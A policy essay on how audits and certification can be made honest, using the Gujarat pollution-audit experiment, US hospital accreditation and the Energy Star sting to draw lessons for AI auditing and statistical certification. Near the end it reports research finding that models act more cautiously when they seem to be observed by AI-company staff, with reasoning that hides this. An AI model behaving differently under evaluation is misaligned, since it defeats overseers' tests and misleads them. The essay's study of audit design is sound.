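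The rules were strict on paper. Audit teams needed a new certificate from the regulator every two years, and a firm could audit the same factory for no more than three years in a row. Auditors who filed false reports could lose their certificates. A factory that filed no audit risked closure and the loss of its water and electricity.

Many auditors charged too little to have taken all the measurements they reported. Duflo and colleagues estimated that a proper audit of a textile factory, the most common kind in their study, cost about 40,000 rupees (roughly $800 at the time). Factories reported paying 24,000 on average, and auditors and factory managers said that some reports sold for as little as 10,000. The regulator trusted the reports so little that it hardly reviewed them. Industry went to court to get rid of the audits, on the grounds that the regulator did not follow them up.

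A ban on fees that depend on the audit's result, like California's for its designated AI auditors, would not have been enough in Gujarat, because a lenient auditor could also expect to be rewarded with next year's contract.

### What the researchers changed

Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator in 2009 and 2010 to test a different system in a study of 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly assigned 233 factories to the new system, while the other 240 continued to hire their own auditors.

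| | Ordinary system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor? | The factory | The researchers, at random |
| Who pays? | The factory, 24,000 rupees on average | A central fund, 45,000 rupees on average |
| Does anyone repeat the measurements? | Hardly ever | Yes, for a random 20% of readings |
| Does accuracy affect pay? | No | Yes, in the second year |

Staff from independent engineering colleges did the re-checks. They measured the same pollutants at the same places, typically ten days after the auditor, and did not announce their visits. Auditors knew that re-checks would happen but not where. If each of an auditor's ten factories has a 20% chance of a re-check, the auditor has about an 89% chance of facing at least one, so it could not assume that inventing all its readings would go undetected.

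In the second year, the researchers compared each auditor's readings with the re-checks and paid auditors by accuracy. The most accurate half got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next 25% got 40,000 and the least accurate 25% got 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

### What happened to the readings

Near the end of the second year, the researchers also had the colleges re-check some factories under the ordinary system, without warning the auditors. This let them compare honesty under the two systems. Across all pollutants, their estimates imply the following shares of readings above the legal limit:

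| | Ordinary system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| According to the re-checks | 44.3% | 38.5% |
| According to the auditors | 15.5% | 33.1% |
| Violations the auditors left out | 28.8 points | 5.4 points |

The new system therefore removed about 80% of the false reports of compliance, but its auditors still reported suspiciously many readings just below the limit.

The pattern was clearest for particles in chimney smoke. Under the ordinary system, auditors reported 7% of readings above the limit, but 59% were above it in the re-checks. Auditors reported 73% of readings between three quarters of the limit and the limit, but only 19% of the re-checks fell in that range. A reading just under the limit keeps the factory out of trouble and looks less suspicious than a very low one.

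Factories knew in advance when the auditor was coming, so some may have run their filters properly for the day. That could explain part of the gap between the audits and the re-checks even if the auditors were honest. But it can't easily explain why the gap was so much smaller under the new system, where factories also knew the dates. The German certifier of PIP's breast implants also announced its visits. Both that case and the Gujarat figures are reasons to include some surprise checks.

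Nine audit firms worked under both systems in the first year and 15 in the second. Duflo and colleagues compared each firm with itself and found that its readings were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance at factories under the new system. The same firms knew how to measure pollution properly and did so more often when they had a reason to, so the result does not depend on better auditors joining the new system.

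### What happened to the pollution

The researchers measured pollution at factories from both groups about six months after the last audits. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system (a standard deviation measures how much readings vary). The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.02 to 0.41, so the evidence for a reduction is reasonable but its size is uncertain. Most of the improvement was in water pollution, and the estimated change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from zero.

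A few extremely dirty factories under the ordinary system account for part of the difference. When the researchers capped the highest 1% of readings, the estimated reduction fell to 0.11 standard deviations and was barely statistically significant. They think the extreme readings were real, because those factories had records of violations and their other samples were also high.

The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed, because the factories that cleaned up were mostly far above the limit and stayed above it. An honest audit gave the dirtiest factories a much stronger reason to act than it gave the others, because the regulator rarely took severe action over small violations. When its own inspectors found pollution less than one and a half times the limit, it threatened closure or cut off the electricity in under 10% of cases. Above ten times the limit, it did so in over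 70%.

The experiment therefore supports combining honest audits with a regulator that uses them. It provides much less evidence about audits that have no consequences, such as New York's bias audits of hiring tools. If Gujarat's regulator had ignored the better reports too, the factories would probably have kept polluting.

### Which part made the difference?

The new system combined random assignment, central payment, re-checks and, later, bonuses, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of each. Duflo and colleagues judged their sample too small to test the parts separately, since testing every combination of the four would have required 16 groups of only about 30 factories each.

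The researchers also argue that some of the changes would do little on their own. If factories still chose their auditors, auditors would still benefit from a reputation for leniency, even with some re-checks. If the researchers assigned auditors at random but paid them too little, the auditors could not afford to take the measurements. If they paid more but didn't check the work, an auditor could keep the extra money or pass some of it back to the factory.

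Higher pay alone does not seem to have been enough to make auditors report honestly. They received 21,000 rupees more per audit than under the ordinary system, but the researchers estimated that doing the work properly cost 26,000 rupees more. On average, an auditor would have made more money by taking the higher fee and continuing to invent readings. The risk of getting caught and losing the work probably mattered too.

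There is some separate evidence that the bonuses helped. When they began, at the start of the second year, the pollution that auditors reported under the new system jumped by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the ordinary system. But the researchers had not assigned the bonuses at random, so something else that changed at the same time could have contributed. There is weaker evidence that the re-checks helped. Auditors under the ordinary system became more accurate if one of their factories had recently been re-checked.

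The researchers tentatively estimated that the new system cost about $1,300 per factory and brought benefits worth $7,300, mainly from less pollution. They warned that the calculation depends on strong assumptions, including an incomplete estimate of what it cost factories to clean up.

The study also lasted only two years, and the colleges might eventually start colluding with the auditors. Changing who pays the auditor does not help if a company can avoid the audit. About 30% of the factories filed no audit in a typical year under either system, despite the threat of closure. The researchers found signs that the dirtiest factories under the ordinary system were especially likely not to file, much as New York employers can avoid publishing a bad bias audit.

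Some of the method would carry over easily to AI. A second team could rerun a random sample of the tests in a hiring tool's bias audit and compare the results, as long as the developer had kept the same version of the tool. Paying auditors for accuracy would be harder when they have to judge whether a frontier developer's safety precautions are adequate, because nobody has a correct answer to compare their judgement with. Duflo and colleagues also suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year where they need time to learn a client's business, as financial auditors do. Auditors of frontier AI developers would need that time too.

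### Two ways to inspect a hospital

American hospitals use both private and public inspectors, so the two can be compared. To receive money from Medicare, the federal health insurance programme mainly for people over 65, a hospital must meet federal health and safety conditions. It can have state inspectors check this, or it can pay a private accreditor approved by the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare. In fiscal 2021, 82% of eligible hospitals used a private accreditor, according to CMS's *FY 2022 Report to Congress (RTC)* (2025). The largest accreditor, the Joint Commission, covered about 2,900 of some 3,500 accredited hospitals.

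Lam, Figueroa and colleagues (2018), in *Association between patient outcomes and accreditation in US hospitals*, examined whether patients did better at accredited hospitals. They studied 4.2 million Medicare admissions in 2014 for 15 common medical conditions and six types of surgery. Of the 4,400 hospitals, 3,337 had private accreditation and 1,063 had state inspections. After adjusting for differences between the patients and the hospitals, they found:

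| Outcome | Accredited | State-inspected |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths within 30 days, medical conditions | 10.2% | 10.6% |
| Deaths within 30 days, surgery | 2.4% | 2.4% |
| Readmissions within 30 days, medical conditions | 22.4% | 23.2% |
| Readmissions within 30 days, surgery | 15.9% | 15.6% |
| Patients' rating, out of five stars | 3.2 | 3.4 |

The difference in deaths among medical patients would mean about 40 fewer deaths per 10,000 patients at accredited hospitals, which would matter a great deal if accreditation caused it. But it did not meet the strict threshold for statistical significance that Lam and colleagues set in advance because they were testing several outcomes. The difference in readmissions among medical patients did. Patients were slightly happier at state-inspected hospitals, though only about three in ten answered the survey.

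Most of the state-inspected hospitals were in rural areas, and about 93% had fewer than 100 beds, compared with 34% of those that the Joint Commission accredited. Statistical adjustment can only partly correct for these differences. Lam and colleagues point out that richer hospitals are more likely to choose accreditation, which should have made accreditation look better than it is.

Their study suggests that hospitals that paid a private accreditor did not get clearly better results for their patients than hospitals that relied on state inspectors. It is sometimes read as evidence that accreditation doesn't work, but it can't show that, because every hospital in it had some kind of inspection. The results would look much the same whether private accreditors and state inspectors were both very useful or both nearly useless.

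### The case for accreditation

In an opinion column replying to the study, Pellegrini (2019) counted 170 published articles that analysed accreditation or certification statistically. Of these, 135 had favourable results, 22 neutral, nine mixed and four negative. He argued that researchers should measure the outcomes that accreditation is designed to improve.

That is fair, but a count of favourable articles gives a weak study as much weight as a strong one. Many studies also measure whether hospitals follow the procedures that accreditors check, though patients care more about whether they recover. Hospitals have an obvious reason to follow those procedures more closely before an inspection.

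A later review, *The impact of hospital accreditation on the quality of healthcare*, covers 24 studies of patients' outcomes. Fifteen found benefits, five found none, and no study found harm overall. Some of the favourable studies found fewer deaths in hospitals that complied well with accreditation standards than in hospitals that complied badly. This suggests that the standards measure something important, but it does not show that inspections made the hospitals better, since a well-run hospital would probably comply well and lose fewer patients even without inspections.

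Studies of inspection visits provide stronger evidence of cause and effect. Lam and colleagues cite research by Barnett and others, who found that patients admitted to hospital during the week of an unannounced Joint Commission visit were less likely to die, but that death rates then returned to their previous level. Hospitals can apparently do better when inspectors are present, but an occasional visit does not make the improvement last.

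Which accreditor a hospital uses seems to matter little. *Hospital Accreditation Type and Patient Safety Outcomes* compares hospitals accredited by the Joint Commission with those accredited by its competitor DNV on 24 measures. Only deaths from heart failure differed significantly, in the Joint Commission's favour. With 24 comparisons at the usual 5% threshold, about one significant difference would be expected by chance.

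### What the accreditors missed

CMS used to test accreditors much as the researchers in Gujarat tested auditors. State inspectors visited a sample of accredited hospitals within 60 days of the accreditor's visit, without knowing what it had found. CMS then checked whether the accreditor had reported the serious deficiencies that the state found. A deficiency counted as serious if the hospital failed to meet an entire Medicare condition.

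In fiscal 2019, state inspectors found serious deficiencies at 48 of 99 hospitals, and the accreditor had missed at least one of them at 42 of those 48. In fiscal 2020, before the pandemic stopped the visits, inspectors found serious deficiencies at 19 of 40 hospitals, and the accreditors had missed some of them at 18 of the 19.

CMS divides the number of facilities with a missed deficiency by all the facilities that the state revisited, including those with nothing serious to find. It calls the result the disparity rate. GAO, the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programmes for Congress, warned in 2004 that CMS's measure could mask problems with the Joint Commission's performance. The figures for fiscal 2019 illustrate the danger:

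| Type of facility | Revisited | With serious deficiencies | Accreditor missed some | Disparity rate | Share of problem facilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospitals | 99 | 48 | 42 | 42% | 88% |
| Outpatient surgery centres | 67 | 26 | 23 | 34% | 88% |
| Hospices | 32 | 6 | 6 | 19% | 100% |
| Home health agencies | 84 | 8 | 7 | 8% | 88% |

Accreditors of hospitals and accreditors of home health agencies both missed serious deficiencies at 88% of the facilities where the state found any (last column). The official rate makes the home health accreditors look about five times as good because home health agencies had fewer serious deficiencies to miss. An AI regulator that used the official method could likewise overrate its auditors if most of the systems they audited were harmless.

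These figures don't prove that accreditors miss nearly everything. A facility counts as missed even if the accreditor found several serious deficiencies and overlooked one. Some problems may have appeared in the weeks between the two visits, and the state inspectors may sometimes have been wrong or too strict. Many of the deficiencies concerned the building, including fire safety, rather than medical care. CMS also cautions that a high rate does not necessarily mean an accreditor did poor work, and the comparison does not show what accreditors found that the state missed. Even so, accreditors missed something at 42 of 48 hospitals, which is too many to attribute to chance.

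### New rules for accreditors

In June 2026, CMS issued a rule to tighten its control of accreditors. CMS (2026) told state agencies that some accreditors had let facilities choose periods when they would not be inspected, or had warned them before inspections. Some facilities had kept their accreditation after Medicare expelled them for breaking its rules.

Accreditors also sold advice to the hospitals they inspected, including practice inspections. The new rule bans these before a facility's first inspection and in the 12 months before it renews its accreditation, according to CMS (2026). Accreditors will have to use Medicare's own standards, and those that perform poorly will have to publish a plan to improve. The rule takes effect in June 2027.

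It also replaces the repeat inspections with government observers, who will accompany the accreditor's inspectors and assess how they work. This has advantages, since nothing can change at the hospital between two visits, and an observer can see why an inspector overlooked a problem. However, if hospitals perform better during an inspection week, inspectors may well do the same in front of an observer. In Gujarat, auditors did not know which readings the colleges would repeat, so they had a reason to be careful with all of them. CMS would learn more if it kept a small number of blind repeat inspections alongside the observed ones.

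### The petrol-powered alarm clock

The American Energy Star programme shows what can happen when hardly anyone checks a manufacturer's claims. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) launched the label in 1992 to help people find energy-efficient products, and later ran it with the Department of Energy. By 2009 it covered over 40,000 models. The label was voluntary but valuable to manufacturers. It could qualify buyers for rebates, and federal agencies generally had to buy products with it or a similar efficiency designation.

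For GAO's *Energy Star Program* (2010), investigators set up four fake companies with websites, rented mailboxes and mobile phones. All four became Energy Star partners within two weeks. The investigators then sought the label for 20 products that did not exist and got it for 15.

One of the fake products was a petrol-powered alarm clock the size of a small generator. An automated system handled the application, and officials told the investigators that probably nobody had read the description because the energy figures looked plausible. A computer monitor received approval within 30 minutes. The picture submitted for a room air cleaner showed an electric heater with a feather duster and fly strips attached. Officials queried the claimed efficiency of a dehumidifier, which was 20% higher than that of any on the programme's list, but accepted an email confirming the figure.

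The programme required independent verification for only four of the 20 products:

| Requirement | Products | Approved | Rejected | No decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer's own claim | 16 | 14 | 0 | 2 |
| Independent verification | 4 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Officials rejected a ventilating fan after contacting the organisation that had supposedly tested it and learning that it had not. They also rejected a light bulb because it lacked results from an accredited laboratory, but they approved the air cleaner without asking the named laboratory whether the product met the safety standard. Requiring an outside test therefore did little good unless someone checked that the test had taken place.

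The numbers are small, and the investigators tested whether a determined fraudster could get the label, not how often real manufacturers lied. They also did not test the checks on products already in shops, which officials told GAO included tests of some popular products and complaints from competitors. After rivals complained about how LG tested its refrigerators, for example, the Department of Energy eventually ordered the company to remove the label from some models.

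A manufacturer can buy a competitor's refrigerator and measure its electricity use. An AI company would have more trouble checking a competitor's hiring tool that is sold only to employers, and it could not test a model that the competitor uses only internally. Self-assessment in AI therefore can't rely as much on competitors to catch false claims.

EPA had already planned a stricter system in December 2009, before the investigation became public. Approved laboratories and trade organisations would test most types of product before they received the label. Wendt's *Energy Star Beefs Up Requirements and Enforcement* describes a programme revamping its standards and certification after an embarrassing report. Laboratory tests suit appliances because their energy use can be measured and the programme can set a clear limit. The laboratories also need checking, since the investigators had invented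 a laboratory for a string of decorative lights. Officials had neither accepted nor rejected the lights by the time the investigation ended.

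## Who should check, and what a check can show

The main AI schemes, and the American system for medical devices, differ most in who decides whether a product passes and what happens if it doesn't:

| Scheme | Who examines? | Who decides? | Who pays? | What can the public read? | When again? | What follows failure? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malta's AI certificate | Approved auditor, picked by the developer | Public authority | Developer | Plain-English description of the system | Every two years and after material changes | No certificate, but sale stays legal |
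| EU AI Act, most high-risk uses | Developer | Developer | Developer | Database entry, with gaps | After a substantial modification | Fine or withdrawal, if an authority finds out |
| EU AI Act, outside assessment | Notified body | Notified body | Developer | Database entry, with gaps | Periodic audits, and reassessment to renew the certificate | No sale |
| China, public chatbots | Company and internet regulator | Regulator | Company, for its own tests | The pass marks | In-house, after important updates | No public launch |
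| Vietnam, systems needing certification | Recognised assessment body | The same body | Developer, with help for small firms | Results on a ministry portal | After a significant change | No lawful use |
| New York City, hiring tools | Auditor picked by the employer or vendor | Nobody | Employer or vendor | Summary figures | Every year | Nothing under this law |
| EU, very large platforms | Auditor picked by the platform | Auditor gives an opinion; the Commission can find a breach | Platform | Redacted audit and the platform's response | Every year | Written response, possibly a fine |
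| Illinois, from 2028 | Auditor picked by the developer | Auditor reports; the attorney general can sue | Developer | Summary and redacted report | Every year | Possibly a penalty |
| US medical devices that need review | Mostly the FDA | FDA | Company, partly through fees | Usually a summary | After significant unplanned changes | No sale |

The company under review pays in every row. A public authority approves the product in only three of them, and Malta's approval was voluntary.

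### The case for government certification

Certification makes most sense when the people at risk did not choose the system and nobody can undo the harm, as with software for asylum claims. The agency that buys the software doesn't suffer the harm, so it has little reason to insist on a careful check. A certifying authority can refuse the software before anyone uses it. It doesn't depend on the developer for business, and it can examine security details that would be dangerous to publish.

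The main drawback of government certification is delay, which is easy to overlook because nobody can name the people a late product would have saved. Suppose a diagnostic program would save 100 lives a year and the review takes six months, so 50 people die because of the delay. If a bad program would kill 1,000 people before anyone withdrew it, the review has to stop at least one such program in every 20 applications to be worthwhile. Officials get more blame for approving a bad product than for delaying a good one, so they have a reason to be slow. A government can also use its power over approvals for political ends, as China does with chatbots.

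Defenders of certification can reply that the law should reserve it for a short list of uses, with deadlines, published criteria and a right of appeal. These limits would remove much of the delay. They would do less to prevent political misuse, because a government can favour a friendly company while following a published procedure, but the losing company could at least cite that procedure in court.

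### The case for accredited private auditors

Private auditors can pay market salaries, try several methods at once and serve clients in many countries. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* describes a version of private auditing in which government sets the safety outcomes, licensed verifiers compete to check whether AI companies meet them, and companies opt in to earn a trusted signal and more legal clarity.

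Auditors may compete to please their clients. *AI Gatekeepers* (Langenbucher 2026) explains why the usual safeguard, an auditor's fear of ruining its reputation, may not work for AI. New audit firms have little reputation to lose and may win business by being lenient. Established firms have more to lose, but they may also sell consulting to the companies they audit. Reputation deters leniency only if customers can see when an auditor has failed, and a bad AI audit may never be discovered.

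Licensing advocates reasonably reply that minimum standards help honest auditors as well as the public. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), an auditor's commentary on the White House accord, makes this point about careless firms that undercut careful ones. If a proper audit costs $300,000 and a careless firm charges $100,000, the careful firm will struggle to find clients unless the rules require both to do the same work and someone verifies that they did.

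### The case for publication alone

Under a disclosure rule, a developer can launch without anyone's permission, and researchers, journalists, insurers and competitors can all look for problems that a single examiner would miss. An official who dislikes a chatbot's politics can't use the rule to keep it off the market.

However, readers of published audits need some way to act on what they learn, and job applicants usually have none. Readers also need to see bad results as well as good ones, and most of the New York employers that researchers checked had posted no audit. Supporters can reply that auditors should file every result directly in a public register, and that the readers who can act on the results are often large buyers. A city that buys software for 50 schools can turn down a tool with poor figures, even though an individual parent can't. This reply is convincing where buyers are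 well informed and their interests match those of the people affected, which may not be true of an employer choosing a hiring tool.

Langenbucher proposes that auditors publish their general methods and standards, but only a certificate or a score for each company they audit. She accepts that auditors would lose some trade secrets and that the field might settle on particular methods too early. The compromise would protect the audited companies' secrets, but applicants could learn less than they do under New York's law. They would know how auditors measure bias, but perhaps not how often a particular tool selects people like them.

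### Which checks need public staff?

A government can't certify systems without people who understand them. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compares nine auditing regimes to see how other industries divide the work. Eight are American and cover aircraft, medical software, company accounts, securities ratings, radio devices, and the cybersecurity of nuclear plants, power grids and defence contractors. The ninth is the EU's system of platform audits.

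They rated each regime on four factors that together they call "criticality": how uncertain the risks are, how badly outsiders could suffer, how hard it is to verify compliance, and how sensitive the information is. They also rated how far a few companies dominate the market. They then ranked the regimes by how much public bodies are involved in developing audits, collecting the evidence and judging it.

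Public bodies tended to do more of the checking where criticality and market concentration were high. They were most involved in nuclear cybersecurity and aviation, and least involved in accounting, securities ratings and radio devices. Regulators would struggle to test every model of radio device themselves, and the potential harm from these devices is relatively low.

The ratings are crude. The researchers measured uncertainty by the length of the relevant technical standards and the share still in development. They estimated the harm that medical software could do from the entry on accidents involving dangerous goods in Britain's National Risk Register. More importantly, as they acknowledge, the study describes who does the checking, not how well it works, so governments could have chosen badly in all nine cases. Aviation counts as heavily public, yet Boeing's own employees made many of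 the findings on the 737 MAX.

Stein and colleagues recommend that public bodies take a direct part in testing advanced AI for critical risks when the testers need sensitive information or access to a model's inner workings. They would leave reviews of company governance, most security audits and standardised tests of a model's answers largely to private auditors under public supervision. This division is sensible even without the rankings, because if testers find a way to make a model help with a biological weapon, every extra firm that knows the method could leak it.

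To estimate the staff required, they counted the public employees who work on audits in each American regime for which they had enough data, and scaled the numbers to an AI industry with $25 billion in annual revenue:

| Regime | Public audit staff | Scaled to AI |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear cybersecurity | 40 | 1,250–2,000 |
| Aviation | 1,800 | 600–900 |
| Power-grid cybersecurity | Under 30 | 250–400 |
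| Medical devices | 1,200 | 100–200 |
| Accounts, securities ratings and radio devices | About 30 or fewer each | Under 30 |

They conclude that a large jurisdiction such as the US or the EU could need hundreds of staff if the risks stay high and a few developers dominate. The individual figures deserve little trust. The accounting figure counts two officials at the Securities and Exchange Commission and leaves out the separate board that inspects auditors. The appendix lists 36 staff for nuclear cybersecurity, a market of about $0.36 billion. That ratio would scale to 2,500 people, which is above the published range.

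A survey of 11 experts from AI companies, regulators, universities and non-profits gives another estimate. If the risks prove high, each of the four most demanding kinds of test could take 10 to 100 person-months per model. With ten major models a year, the four together could require 33 to 333 full-time staff. The range is very wide, but it also makes "hundreds" plausible.

Finding the right people for an audit may be harder than paying them. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician, says he has audited around 30 AI companies. He told Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, that an audit team needs someone to match every role on the development team. He also thinks a million documents can be as useless to auditors as none, so they mainly need access to staff.

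### Licences, common funds and assigned auditors

A licence can exclude incompetent auditors, but it leaves a company free to hire the most lenient of the rest. Many of Gujarat's auditors reported false readings even though they needed an official certificate to work. They became much more honest after researchers changed who chose, paid and checked them. Licensing AI auditors while still letting companies hire them would resemble Gujarat's system before that change.

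*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes a common fund that selects and pays the assessors. Companies might contribute 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI, which would be roughly $10 million to $50 million for each of the largest companies. If a tester costs $300,000 a year, the four demanding tests in the expert survey would cost about $1 million to $10 million per model, so the contributions would probably cover them. An independent non-profit would run the fund and rotate assessors, who would have a protected channel for reporting interference.

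The weaker part of the plan is that an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, would bring the founders together and provide the initial funding. A company that disliked its assessments could stop contributing unless the law made the payments compulsory.

*We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), a Federation of American Scientists memo, proposes a federal body that would accredit auditors, collect fees from companies that opt in, and assign an auditor to each audit. The memo argues that two recent Supreme Court decisions, *Loper Bright* and *Slaughter*, will weaken agencies' ability to provide neutral technical oversight, and that Congress should therefore have the government supervise private auditors instead.

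This is the best of the three designs on independence, but if political pressure can distort an agency's technical judgement, it can also distort the supervision of a clearinghouse. The companies most worried about an audit also have the least reason to opt in. Random assignment requires a reasonable number of auditors. Two organisations handle almost all the files in the FDA's private review programme, and if AI auditing were that concentrated, a developer could learn what satisfies both.

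Some of the pressure on auditors is social. Amodei wants evaluators to work inside AI companies, and Lilian Edwards, an emeritus law professor at Newcastle University, told Krywko that this was "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". More than 100 people have signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter that supports such arrangements under certain conditions. The evaluators' organisations must not belong to AI companies, do other significant business with them or accept payment that depends on the findings, and they must keep full editorial control. Each company should also have evaluators from several organisations, which must be free to disclose where they disagree. This condition is probably the most useful against social pressure, because one group would find it awkward to ignore a problem that another had reported.

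Victims could also sue careless auditors. Langenbucher opposes strict liability, which would make auditors liable even when they were not at fault. AI rules are still vague, so insurers would struggle to price the risk, and auditors would demand excessive precautions to protect themselves. Auditors also see only part of a system, so they are often not the ones who could prevent the harm most cheaply.

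She is right about strict liability, but an auditor that certifies a model without running the tests it promised should have to pay for the resulting harm. In Europe, it is uncertain whether even that auditor would have to pay. In the PIP breast implant case, French courts found the certifier negligent, while Germany's federal court first cleared it and later held that patients may have a claim, depending on the facts. The AI Act requires notified bodies to carry insurance, but according to Langenbucher it is unclear whether the insurance has to cover victims.

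### What a clean test result proves

Even an honest auditor can report only what its tests can show. Suppose a system fails with probability *p* each time someone uses it. The chance of *n* independent trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*, or about e^(−*pn*) when *p* is small. This falls to 5% when *pn* is about 3, so after *n* trials without a failure, a tester can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*.

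To show that a system fails less than once in 10,000 uses, the tester needs about 30,000 trials without a failure. If the system fails once during testing, the tester needs about 47,000 trials in total. A system that passes may still fail often in wide use, because at 10 million uses a day, a rate just below 1 in 10,000 means almost 1,000 failures a day.

Testing for fairness requires a different calculation because the auditor has to compare groups. Suppose a hiring tool selects about half of applicants, but one group's rate is two percentage points lower than another's. To have an 80% chance of detecting that gap, the auditor needs about 10,000 applicants from each group. Few employers have that many, so a modest bias can easily go unnoticed.

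The 3/*n* rule also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use. A tester might write 300 questions and reword each one 100 times. That makes 30,000 trials, but if the system handles every version of a question the same way, the tester has learnt about as much as from 300, and the upper bound is 1 in 100.

Once a model changes, the old trials no longer count directly towards the bound, because retraining may fix one fault and introduce another. New uses change the mix of inputs, which can also change the failure rate. Suppose a chatbot fails once in 100,000 questions in English but once in 100 in Swahili, and the tester used only English. If Swahili grows to a tenth of all questions, the overall failure rate rises to about 1 in 1,000, even though the model is the same.

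Adversaries are a harder problem because they choose inputs deliberately and can reuse any trick that works. Tests for dangerous abilities are one-sided for a similar reason. A model that breaks into a well-defended network clearly has the ability, but one that fails might have succeeded with a more skilful tester.

A model may also behave differently when it is being tested. In August 2026 researchers at Transluce, a non-profit AI lab, gave models the same tasks while changing who appeared to be asking. The models tended to answer more cautiously and reason at greater length when the user appeared to work for an AI company. The effects were small on average, but newer models' written reasoning no longer shows that they have identified someone, according to Krywko. Chiodo wants auditors to sample a model's behaviour when it doesn't detect that it is being watched. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads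 Transluce, objects that sampling random conversations doesn't help to anticipate new problems. Auditors could do both, using real conversations to check whether the staged tests are misleading.

### A statistical certificate

Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, propose certifying AI systems against a maximum failure probability. A regulator would first publicly set that maximum and the range of inputs it covers. The developer or an assessor would then test the system without examining its internal workings.

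For an image system, the test starts with a picture that the system classifies correctly. The tester makes many slightly altered copies, for example with added glare, and records how confident the system is in the most likely wrong answer for each copy. If these scores follow a bell curve, or can be mathematically adjusted to follow one, the tester can use the curve to estimate how often confidence in a wrong answer would cross a set threshold. The tester then averages the results over many pictures and adds a margin for sampling error.

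Assuming that scores follow a bell curve lets a tester estimate failures rarer than any in the sample, but this assumption is also the method's main weakness. A thousand altered copies can show that the middle of the curve fits, but they provide very little evidence about an event that happens once in a billion times. Levy and Perl also acknowledge that the scores often don't follow a bell curve when a language model reads text with typing errors. In one such case, the estimate was still within 0.17 percentage points of the true figure. An error of that size is acceptable for a failure rate of about 5%, but it is 17 times as large as a limit of 1 in 10,000.

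The margin for sampling error is an even bigger problem. Levy and Perl calculate it with Hoeffding's inequality, a general formula that they concede is very conservative. To shrink the margin to 1 in 10,000 with 95% confidence, a tester would need about 150 million pictures, compared with 30,000 trials without a failure under the 3/*n* rule. Their example is a car's emergency braking system that may fail at most once in a billion operating hours. A margin of one in a billion at 99% confidence would require over 2 × 10^18 pictures, which would take more than 70,000 years to test at a million pictures a second. The paper gives no test results for a real braking system.

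The first stage of the proposal is much better than the second. It makes the regulator state how much risk it accepts, which the EU's AI Act does not do, and lets anyone repeat the test and challenge the certificate. For a narrow task with clear right answers, a regulator could keep that stage, set a realistic limit and simply count failures on fresh cases. An assessor could rerun the test after every update. But the certificate would not cover fairness, deliberate attacks or inputs outside the agreed range, which make up much of what people worry about with hiring tools and chatbots.

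### Who pays for a wrong classification?

Under the EU and Vietnamese laws, the developer makes the first classification. A developer that puts a harmless system in the high tier pays for an unnecessary certificate, and its customers wait longer, but if it puts a dangerous system in the low tier, most of the harm falls on the people the system affects.

Suppose it costs €200,000 to comply with the high-risk rules, and the authority checks one in 20 of the systems that companies declare exempt. A company that cares only about money will classify its system honestly if it expects the fine for a false exemption claim to be more than €4 million. If the authority checks one in five, the fine only has to be more than €1 million.

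Levy and Perl cite two legal scholars who criticise the AI Act's boundaries. Martin Ebers finds its tiers rigid, and Sandra Wachter blames industry lobbying for its broad exemptions. A law can fail because its scope is too narrow, even if everyone classifies systems honestly. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) notes that New York's hiring law appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much.

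A legislature could make a developer that wrongly declared its system exempt liable for any harm the system caused, even if the developer had built it carefully. This liability would work only for injuries that victims notice, so authorities would still have to inspect exempt systems.

Putting too many systems in the high-risk tier can also hurt the public, because assessors have less time to examine each dangerous one. If they have time for 100 thorough examinations a year, and the law requires them to examine 100 dangerous systems and 900 harmless ones, each system gets a tenth of the attention it needs.

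### Does a low-risk system need an audit?

The best argument for auditing systems classified as low-risk is that some of them are misclassified. People disagree about which systems are low-risk. NTIA's *Required Evaluations* cites a submission from HRPA, an employers' group, that opposed requiring third-party audits in employment for the time being, while the EU treats much of the same software as high-risk. Auditing every system could catch classification mistakes and give buyers facts they would otherwise lack.

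Auditing every low-risk system would also be expensive. If a country has 100,000 of them and each audit costs $10,000, the total is $1 billion. If 1% are in the wrong tier, that comes to $1 million for each one found, even if the auditors miss none. A random sample of 2,000 would cost $20 million and find about 20. The cost per discovery is the same, but the government would learn that the error rate was probably between 0.6% and 1.5%, which is enough to judge whether the tier boundary works. Inspectors could then examine more closely the systems that affect many people or attract complaints.

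Routine audits can also mislead. Langenbucher expects people to read a narrow AI certificate as approval of the whole product. The maker of a meeting-notes program might pass an audit of its data security and advertise the result, even though the program regularly credits people with things they never said. For most low-risk systems, a short public declaration of what the developer tested, backed by random audits, would cost far less and be harder to mistake for an endorsement.
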